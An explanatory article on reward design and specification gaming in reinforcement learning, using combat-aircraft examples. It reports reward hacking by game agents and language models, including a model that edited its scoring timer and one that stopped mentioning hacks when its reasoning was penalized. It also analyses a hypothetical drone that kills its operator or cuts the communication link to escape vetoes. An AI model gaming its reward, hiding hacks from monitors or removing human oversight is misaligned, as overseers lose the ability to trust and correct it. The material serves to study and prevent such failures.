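Memory also helps a reward express ordinary caution about gambles. An agent that maximises its average reward prefers a 50% chance of 11 points to a certain 5, since the gamble averages 5.5. A cautious commander might value a return by its square root, and so prefer the certain 5, worth 2.2, to the gamble, worth 1.7 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, if γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can turn every possible return into its square root. The designer can only multiply all returns by a positive constant or add a constant to them. But if the state includes the running total, and there is no discounting, the designer can reward each increase in the total's square root, and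 these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

Skalse and Abate call "always remain able to abort" a *modal* task, because it concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Suppose an aircraft is 100 km from its base with fuel for 150 km. It can abort if the base is open, but not if a storm has closed the base and the next one is 200 km away, even though its position and fuel are the same in both cases. In any one environment, the designer can work out which states the aircraft can return from and penalize the others, but no single reward does this correctly in every environment.

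The instruction depends on what is still possible, so a record of the past doesn't solve this. The state could include a signal for whether a safe way home exists, but calculating it requires a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know in detail. Their objection matters less for computer-generated forces, since the simulator already contains such a model. For a real aircraft, the signal would be only as accurate as the model used to calculate it.

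Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms that can learn some tasks of all three kinds, so an agent may still be able to learn a goal that a Markov reward can't express by using a different method.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by arguing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their best argument uses the example of an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. A very simple reward could therefore require a great deal of intelligence in a complicated enough world.

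Silver and colleagues also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. They preferred using a single reward to methods built for special cases, because a solution to the general problem also solves the special ones.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reversed this last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also works for a single reward, but not the other way round. Källström and Heintz, whose strike aircraft and escort could change their balance of speed and safety without retraining, co-wrote the paper. An agent that sees only a combined score lacks this flexibility because it can't learn about each objective separately. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it can account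 for the full range of social behaviour and human language.

Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger mathematical case. Silver and colleagues are right about weighted sums, but their claim about risk-averse preferences generally holds only if the state includes enough memory, and even memory doesn't help with limits on averages.

The argument from biology is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose importance changes with the situation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) replies that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine the drives and account for their changing importance through the state, since a hungry animal is in a different state from a thirsty one. The same paper argues that the hypothesis does fail when a drive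 sets a minimum for an expected result, which is the same problem as the commander's 5% limit.

Other critics object to more than the use of a single number. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation fails to explain much of natural intelligence, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to the economists' model of people as self-interested maximisers. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing rewards with explicit goals and constraints, partly because rewards make an agent's plans hard to interpret. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), who had all worked on the 2021 study of Markov rewards, count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

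Silver and Sutton have since suggested that user feedback could refine an agent's reward function, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. That would let people correct a reward after training has begun, but it leaves open whether a single number can express everything they want.

The two sides also disagree about what the pebble collector shows. Silver and colleagues present it as a route to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, built to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. The example can support both sides, since an agent may become very capable by maximising a reward that nobody should have given it. Vamplew and colleagues add that even if a single reward could produce the right behaviour, designing it might not be feasible.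 For instance, one can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival, but this does little to help an engineer write a reward that would make a machine behave like one.

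## Specification gaming

Real agents, like the hypothetical pebble collector, have often maximised a written reward in ways their designers did not want. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call it reward hacking. A student does something similar by copying homework to get the mark without learning the material.

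### A boat and a block

The best-known case is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which players are supposed to finish a boat race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

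The boat resembles the bicycle program that rode in circles, but its reward was the game's own score. OpenAI had not added a bonus, although Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward. Staying in the lagoon already scored higher than finishing the race, so potential-based shaping would not have helped.

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020. In one, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the block raises that face, but so does flipping it over, which is easier, and the agent learned to do that. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. A designer can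 easily forget these requirements because a person would not need to be told them.

### Bugs, tampering and wrong goals

Specification gaming is something an agent does, whereas a *coding bug* is a fault in the software that exists whether or not an agent finds it. Gaming doesn't require a bug, since CoastRunners awarded its points correctly, but it can involve exploiting one. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. Krakovna and colleagues count this as gaming because the designer had wrongly assumed that the physics were right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a programming error in the reward function itself, since exploiting the error is, for the agent, as valid as any other way to earn reward. A bug that only makes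 the agent fail, such as a wrong altitude reading that leads it to crash, is not gaming.

In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that stores the score. The cleaning robot in Osei's gridworld did not tamper when it threw a rug over the dirt, because the sensor still worked and correctly found no visible dirt. Editing the sensor's count would have been tampering. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction somewhat imprecise. For example, a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess could be classed either way.

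Specification gaming is also hard to identify when the reward depends on people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that has to satisfy its users. It can give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both raise its reward, but nudging changes the preferences the system was supposed to serve.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose an aircraft earns points only for reaching its target, and in every training flight the target lies north of the base. The aircraft may learn to fly north instead of toward the target. If the next target lies to the south, it flies the wrong way and earns nothing. Amodei and colleagues put such failures in a separate category, in which the designer has the right objective but the training data are too narrow. Designers can detect such a failure from the low score, as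 they can with any learning gap.

### Cheating or ingenuity

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The flipped block was also unexpected, but AlphaGo's move helped to win the game, which was what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between such solutions.

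Skalse and colleagues mention an intermediate case. Half-Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that researchers use to compare learning algorithms, mainly by its forward speed. In 2021 an agent learned to turn cartwheels, and it beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. This was a success as a test of learning algorithms, but it would have been gaming if the designers had wanted a running style for a real robot. If they had never considered whether the runner should stay on its feet, the definition doesn't determine whether the cartwheels were gaming until they decide.

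Kotaku reports that Krakovna used the term in an earlier post for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This excludes clumsy agents but doesn't settle whether the cartwheel counts, since it isn't clumsy. A practical test is to show the behaviour to the designer and ask whether they would keep the policy or rewrite the reward. Designers with different purposes may give different answers about the same agent.

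### Causes that many designers share

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared six months before OpenAI's post about the boat. In it, Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes, which they illustrated mostly with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- *Partly observed goals.* The designer wants a clean office but can reward only what the robot sees, so the robot can close its eyes.
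- *Complicated systems.* The more complex an agent and its available strategies are, the more likely it is that one of them exploits the reward, just as longer programs contain more bugs.
- *Abstract concepts.* A reward for something like "tidy" may need a neural network to judge it, and specially chosen inputs can fool such networks.
- *Goodhart's law.* A measure that normally goes along with success stops doing so once it becomes the target. A robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.
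- *Feedback loops.* If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks and become more popular still, whether or not they are useful.
- *Rewards located in the world.* A sensor or circuit has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could alter it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes *negative side effects*. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there are too many other things the robot could damage to list. When a reward depends on only one aspect of the world, the agent has no reason to preserve anything else, so it will do a lot of damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

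Amodei and colleagues proposed several partial remedies. Capping the reward removes the incentive to seek rare, very large payoffs, but it does not stop a robot from closing its eyes. Combining several rewards makes gaming harder, unless one bad behaviour raises all of them. A designer can also deliberately plant a weakness and stop the agent if it exploits it, though a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it. They concluded that fully solving the problem seemed very difficult.

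### When a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form. They compare a proxy reward with a *true reward*, which scores the intended objective perfectly. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If J₁ is a policy's average return under one reward and J₂ its average return under the other, this means that for some policies π and π′,

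J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose a commander values a hit on the target at 2 points and a safe return at 1 point. The designer leaves out the safe return, so the proxy gives 2 points for a hit and nothing else. If a policy either always or never hits the target, and either always or never returns safely, there are four possible policies.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
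| Hits and returns | 3 | 2 |
| Hits and is lost | 2 | 2 |
| Misses and returns | 1 | 0 |
| Misses and is lost | 0 | 0 |

The proxy treats some unequal policies as equal, but it never reverses the true order, because the missing term is worth less than the one that remains. The pair is therefore unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example with a house of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

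If policies can involve chance, however, a worse policy can get a higher proxy reward than a better one. A policy that hits 60% of the time and always returns has a true reward of 2.2 and a proxy reward of 1.2. One that hits 70% of the time and never returns has a true reward of only 1.4, but its proxy reward is also 1.4.

Even if the missing term is put back with almost the right weight, the proxy can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose the proxy gives 2 points for a hit and 0.9 for a return, instead of the correct 1. A policy that hits 20% of the time and always returns scores 1.4 on the true reward and 1.3 on the proxy. A policy that hits 68% of the time and never returns scores 1.36 on both, so it ranks below the first policy on the true reward but above it on the proxy.

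A graph with the share of hits on one axis and the share of returns on the other helps to explain why. Unless two rewards weigh hits and returns in the same proportion, moving in some directions on the graph raises one reward and lowers the other. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, some of them will differ in one of those directions. The four all-or-nothing policies are isolated points, so there may be no two that differ in such a direction.

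Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. The graph then has an axis for each pair of state and action, showing how often a policy takes that action in that state. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that involve little chance, doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, such as all those without any chance, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. But the simplification that seems natural to a designer may still be hackable.

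The theorem proves only that the two rewards disagree about some pair of policies, but Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* presents it as proof that hacking is inevitable with an imperfect proxy. With weights of 2 and 0.9, an aircraft that can always hit and always return scores highest by doing both, which is what the commander wants. The disagreement over the two mediocre policies would lose at most 0.04 points, yet the definition makes no distinction between that and a disaster. The definition also counts policies that have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

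They accept that their definition may be too strict, but it implies that a reward written for a narrow task will be hackable when paired with a true reward that covers everything people value. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

A later definition is closer to what designers worry about. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. They define reward hacking as training on the proxy that produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

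Suppose ordinary flights hit 60% of the time and always return, for an average true reward of 2.2. Among these flights, the proxy that counts only hits is perfectly correlated with the true reward. But one policy that maximises this proxy always hits and never returns, which earns a true reward of only 2. The proxy is therefore hackable under this definition too, while the one with weights of 2 and 0.9 is not.

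### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Training on a proxy reward often raises the true reward at first and lowers it later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises until the policy reaches the edge of the region. From there the policy can only move along the edge, and a move that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

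In another version of the aircraft example, a hit is worth 2 points and a return 1, and the proxy counts only hits. An aircraft can hit two thirds of its targets and always return, but each further percentage point of hits lowers the return rate by three percentage points. Training starts with a cautious policy.

| Stage | Hits | Returns | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 90% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
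| Edge reached | 70% | 90% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Fully trained | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both rewards rise up to the edge. After that, the aircraft gains hits by sacrificing itself, and the true reward falls from 2.3 to 2.0 while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who sees only the proxy would notice nothing except slower progress.

Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit θ for the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement on the graph falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. In the example, the angle is about 27 degrees, which has a sine of 0.45. Along the edge, the proxy rises at 0.32 times its highest possible rate, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 2.3.

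This caution can reduce the true reward. If a safe return were really worth only half a point, the true reward would be 1.85 at the edge and 2.0 at the end, so a designer who still used the 27-degree limit would stop too soon.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Stopping early prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% is not an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random.

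The method also depends on θ, the designer's chosen limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward. A designer who knew that distance would already know a good deal about what the proxy is missing. If the limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the agent does as much harm as it would without early stopping.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when an agent becomes more capable while its faulty reward stays the same. They wrote nine faulty reward functions, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane over a river in the game Riverraid. They distinguished three kinds of fault. In *misweighting*, the reward includes the right goals but gives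 them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* fault, it measures a goal by the wrong quantity. In a fault of *scope*, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
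|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
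| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of expected cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The traffic agent with the average-speed reward shows how a sudden fall can happen. It controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped car never got to work. This change in behaviour was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

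Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. The Riverraid agent with too little weight on smooth movement did not get worse as its network grew, but it lost true reward when trained for long enough. Giving the traffic agent more precise control of its cars also lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies had been poor measures from the start. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even in trained agents. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. A designer who tests a proxy by checking that it usually agrees with the intended objective could therefore approve one that later fails.

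Pan and colleagues made all nine proxies faulty on purpose, so the five failures don't show how often reward functions fail in practice. Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a fall in true reward as networks grew, compared with four of the other five. This might mean a slightly wrong weight is less dangerous than a missing or replaced goal, but nine cases are too few to be sure.

Two of the failures also depend on whose objective is used. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They failed only because the true reward also penalized the political damage from restrictions imposed before the public sees signs of infection. Some patients and doctors would call the larger insulin networks a success because they lowered the patient's health risk, even though the extra insulin cost more than the emergency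 visits it prevented.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. They report results for three detectors on five tasks. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### Penalizing the exploit

If designers know how an agent games its reward, they can penalize the exploit. Osei did this with the cleaning robot, which had hidden dirt under rugs and delivered none of it to the bin. The new reward subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. To help the robot find the longer route of taking dirt to the bin, Osei also trained it on examples of correct cleaning, which made up half of each training batch.

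The robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. The sensor counted 23 for both the cheating robot and the improved one, so nobody could have told them apart by the score they were trained on. Osei writes that the improved robot delivered all the dirt it picked up, but the paper's count shows one penalty and no covered dirt, so the robot must still have been holding one piece at the end.

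Osei proves that, in this small world, the gain in the sensor's count always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalized acts. The improved robot, for example, gained 3 from 2 deliveries and 1 penalized act. A strict limit on penalized acts would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given gain. But the proof works because Osei built the world and knew every way of gaming the sensor, and the experiment used only one layout.

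### Language models and their tests

The same problem affects language models that learn to write software. It is convenient to reward a model for passing automatic tests, but a model can sometimes pass them without solving the task. According to Longterm Wiki, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's model o3 gamed between 1 and 2% of its task attempts, sometimes by modifying the timer that measured its performance. The rate was 43 times higher when the model could see the scoring function. Those tasks may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that a loophole is easier to find when the rule is visible. Changing the timer is also tampering, since the timer produces part of the score.

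Researchers have now collected such cases on a larger scale. The Terminal Wrench dataset, cited in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), contains 331 environments with hackable rewards and 3,632 recorded exploits.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for signs of gaming. Penalizing a model when its reasoning mentions a hack may make gaming harder to spot without reducing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on the reasoning, using an existing small run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

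If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A penalty on what a model writes is itself a proxy, since it punishes words in order to prevent hacks. In this run, the model mentioned a smaller share of its hacks but did not hack less.

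Hacking might have increased anyway, so the run doesn't show that training on the reasoning caused the increase. There is stronger evidence that this training caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, because in a comparable run without it, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

### Would a tester catch it?

One might object that these cases are curiosities, since anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see the fault, and a competent tester would fix the reward before it did any harm. This objection has some merit. Amodei and colleagues accept that developers of relatively simple systems can often correct such faults with little effort, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Several of the classic cases were also research demonstrations in which nothing was at stake.

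But testers can fix only the problems their tests reveal. Amodei and colleagues mention an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that keeps time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. A tester at the same bench would have found that the circuit worked, because it would have failed only when somebody moved it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged the result. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person into thinking it had grasped the object.

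The timing of the test also matters, because a tester who approved the smaller traffic networks would have had no reason to expect a larger one to park the car on the ramp. If developers use the test results as a reward, the agent learns to pass the test, much as Google's model learned to mention a smaller share of its hacks. Tests are more reliable when developers keep them out of training and measure the intended objective directly, for example by counting the dirt in the bin, but for many objectives nobody has a direct measure.

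The objection is strongest for computer-generated forces, because a designer can replay thousands of flights, pilots can watch them, and a bad policy usually requires no more than another training run. But PHANG-MAN's designers watched playbacks and played test matches, and the agent they entered in the final still tended to break off close attacks.

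## What combat scores leave out

Heron Systems' agent beat PHANG-MAN in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials by attacking head-on. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not face off directly, but the contest's score had no term for these rules. Combat scores also tend to leave out the human operator's authority and the laws of war, which are harder to add.

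### Five hundred feet

The Heron agent scored 213 kills against the other teams' programs and died 16 times. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, and the pilot never fired a shot.

The 500-foot rule prevents accidents in practice fights. It is also useful in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine. Neither near misses nor debris mattered in the contest simulator.

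The damage formula also strongly discouraged following the rule. If two aircraft approach head-on at 400 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by about 1,350 feet per second. A pilot turning at 9 g, about the limit for an F-16, needs 1.9 seconds to pass 500 feet to one side of an opponent that holds its course, and must begin the turn about 2,500 feet away. The guns worked between 500 and 3,000 feet and did the most damage at the closest range, so a pilot who turned away in time would give up about 96% of the damage available in the pass.

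By the standards of the contest, this was a fair win rather than specification gaming. Heron wanted to win, and its agent did so under rules that applied to all eight teams. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, says its goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres. He also called the simulation a "limited environment". The same behaviour would be gaming if an air force used the score to train a sparring partner for its students, because the intended objective would then include the students' safety.

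In combat, the right size for the missing debris penalty depends on the aircraft. When a pilot is aboard, debris matters as much in war as in practice. An air force might accept the risk for a cheap uncrewed aircraft. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the writer Peter Singer on using such aircraft to absorb enemy fire.

A designer could subtract points from any aircraft that comes within 500 feet of another. But in a head-on pass, both aircraft break the rule at the same time. If both lose points, an agent can hold its course and leave the other to turn away or lose points too, as in the game of chicken. Human pilots already have a strong reason to avoid a collision, and an instructor can decide afterwards who was at fault.

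### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme later tested learned agents in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In September 2023, the X-62A flew the first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights and that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet in nose-to-nose engagements. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

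DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Heron's agent would have had a much worse record. But 2,000 feet is four times the minimum distance, so the flights don't show what the agents would have done if they had needed to fly closer to win. DARPA's programme manager would not say who won because the results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much performance the agents gave up to comply with the rules.

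Officials have explained very little about how they trained the agents to follow the rules. DARPA's announcement mentions new methods for training and testing compliance with collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire, but does not describe the methods. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the agents earned reward in simulation for doing the right thing. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before the live flights. Neither account gives the reward terms or the number of violations in simulation.

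It is also unclear whether the agents had learned to keep their distance or whether separate software blocked forbidden manoeuvres. The two would look the same to the pilot of the other aircraft, but an agent that relies on a filter may have no tendency to keep its distance if the filter breaks. Engineers also changed the software between flights, more than 100,000 lines in all, so the clean record covers several versions.

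### The drone that attacked its operator

The safety pilots never had to stop the X-62A's agent in a dogfight. In May of the same year, 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that lost points whenever someone stopped it. The drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Hamilton described this as a simulated test, according to the conference report quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. After it learned that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

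Nobody had run such a test. Hamilton soon told the conference's organisers that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no further details of the thought experiment's origin. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody would need to run the experiment to see this.

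Several things would all have to be true for a learner to behave this way:

- The reward counts every destroyed site, whether or not the operator approved it.
- A refusal stops the drone, but silence does not. If each strike needs a fresh "yes", killing the operator ends the drone's chance to score.
- The simulation includes the operator and the tower as objects that weapons can destroy, and the drone can fire at them without permission.
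- The run continues after the operator's death, and the drone keeps collecting points.
- The drone either tries the attack by chance often enough to learn that it pays, or can predict the result from a model of its situation.

A competent designer would probably break at least one of these conditions without thinking about it. The War Zone asks why the designers would subtract points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making them impossible, for example by fencing off the area. Still, the incentive in the story is real, and a simple numerical example shows how it depends on the reward.

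Suppose there are ten sites, each worth 1 point, and the operator approves seven. Silence counts as permission. The table compares a reward for every site, the same reward with a 5-point penalty for killing the operator, and a reward for approved sites only.

| Behaviour | Every site | Every site, with penalty | Approved sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator first | 10 | 5 | 0 |
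| Destroys the tower first | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hides doubtful evidence, so that the operator approves nine | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The penalty removes the reason to kill the operator only on short missions, and it doesn't remove the reason to destroy the tower. With twenty sites, obeying earns 14 points and killing the operator earns 20 − 5 = 15.

Awarding points only for approved sites is much better, because the drone then needs a working operator. But it also rewards the drone for obtaining more approvals by any available means. The drone could leave out the image that shows a bus next to the launcher, or ask again until the operator gives in. If it could forge the approval signal, it would earn all 10 points. If the operator approves all the strikes in advance but can withdraw approval later, the drone gains by cutting the link once it has the approvals. The designer can prevent this by counting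 only approvals that are still valid when the drone fires.

An operator can approve a wrong recommendation even if the machine hasn't deceived them. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether someone who supervises several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an operator approves nearly everything, a reward for approved targets is almost the same as a reward for every target.

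### Learning not to avoid interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked when a learner can be stopped repeatedly without gaining an incentive to avoid being stopped. They treated an interruption as an outside force that replaces the learner's chosen action with another, such as "turn home".

Suppose a drone can fly to a distant target worth 10 points or a near one worth 6, and the operator recalls it from half of the distant flights. A learner that averages its scores, counting recalled flights as zero, values the distant target at 5, so the operator's recalls lead it to pursue the near one instead.

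Q-learning, the method described in the first section, avoids this. When it updates its estimate for setting out, it uses the value of the *best* next action, which is to fly on and earn 10, even though the operator forced the drone to turn home. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the drone took next, so its estimate falls towards 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and showed how to modify Sarsa so that it is too.

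Whether Hamilton's drone gains by removing its operator therefore depends on how the veto works. If the software replaces "fire" with "hold fire" and records "hold fire" as the drone's action, a Q-learner's estimate of the value of firing stays high whether or not the operator is there, so the drone gains nothing by removing the operator. But if the drone chooses "fire" and a lock stops the weapon, the drone learns that firing earns nothing while the operator objects, so it can gain points by removing the operator.

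The replacement method has two weaknesses. First, to learn what reward firing would have earned, the drone needs some practice runs in which the veto fails. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable with live weapons. Second, the trained drone would fire at forbidden targets if the override ever broke, because it has learned to ignore vetoes when it plans and has not learned to avoid those targets for the reasons behind the vetoes.

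*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, describes a machine that has a reason to accept a veto. The machine is unsure how much a person values an action but assumes the person knows. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose a proposed strike is worth +10 to the commander with a probability of 70%, and −20 with a probability of 30%, because the target may be a civilian vehicle. The machine's options have these average values:

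- Strike at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switch off: 0.
- Let the commander decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The commander stops the bad strikes and allows the good ones, so leaving the off switch alone serves the machine's own objective. If the commander makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of leaving the switch alone becomes 7 − 13e, which is higher than the value of striking at once as long as e is below 46%.

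The result depends on how sure the machine is that the strike is good. If it is 99% sure, it gains by waiting only if the commander errs less than 2% of the time, and if it is completely sure, it gains nothing. An agent trained on a fixed combat score may be uncertain about what its sensors show, but it treats the score as exactly what it should maximise. Like the machine that is completely sure, it has no reason to let a person correct it.

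### Two rules of law

The law of armed conflict regulates violence in ways that are hard to turn into points. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

A designer might give 100 points for destroying a missile launcher and subtract c points for each civilian killed. Suppose an attack now would probably kill four civilians. In an hour the street will be empty, but there is a 30% chance that the launcher will have left. Attacking now scores 100 − 4c and waiting scores 70 on average, so the agent waits only if c is above 7.5. By choosing c, the designer sets an exchange rate between civilian lives and launchers, even if unintentionally.

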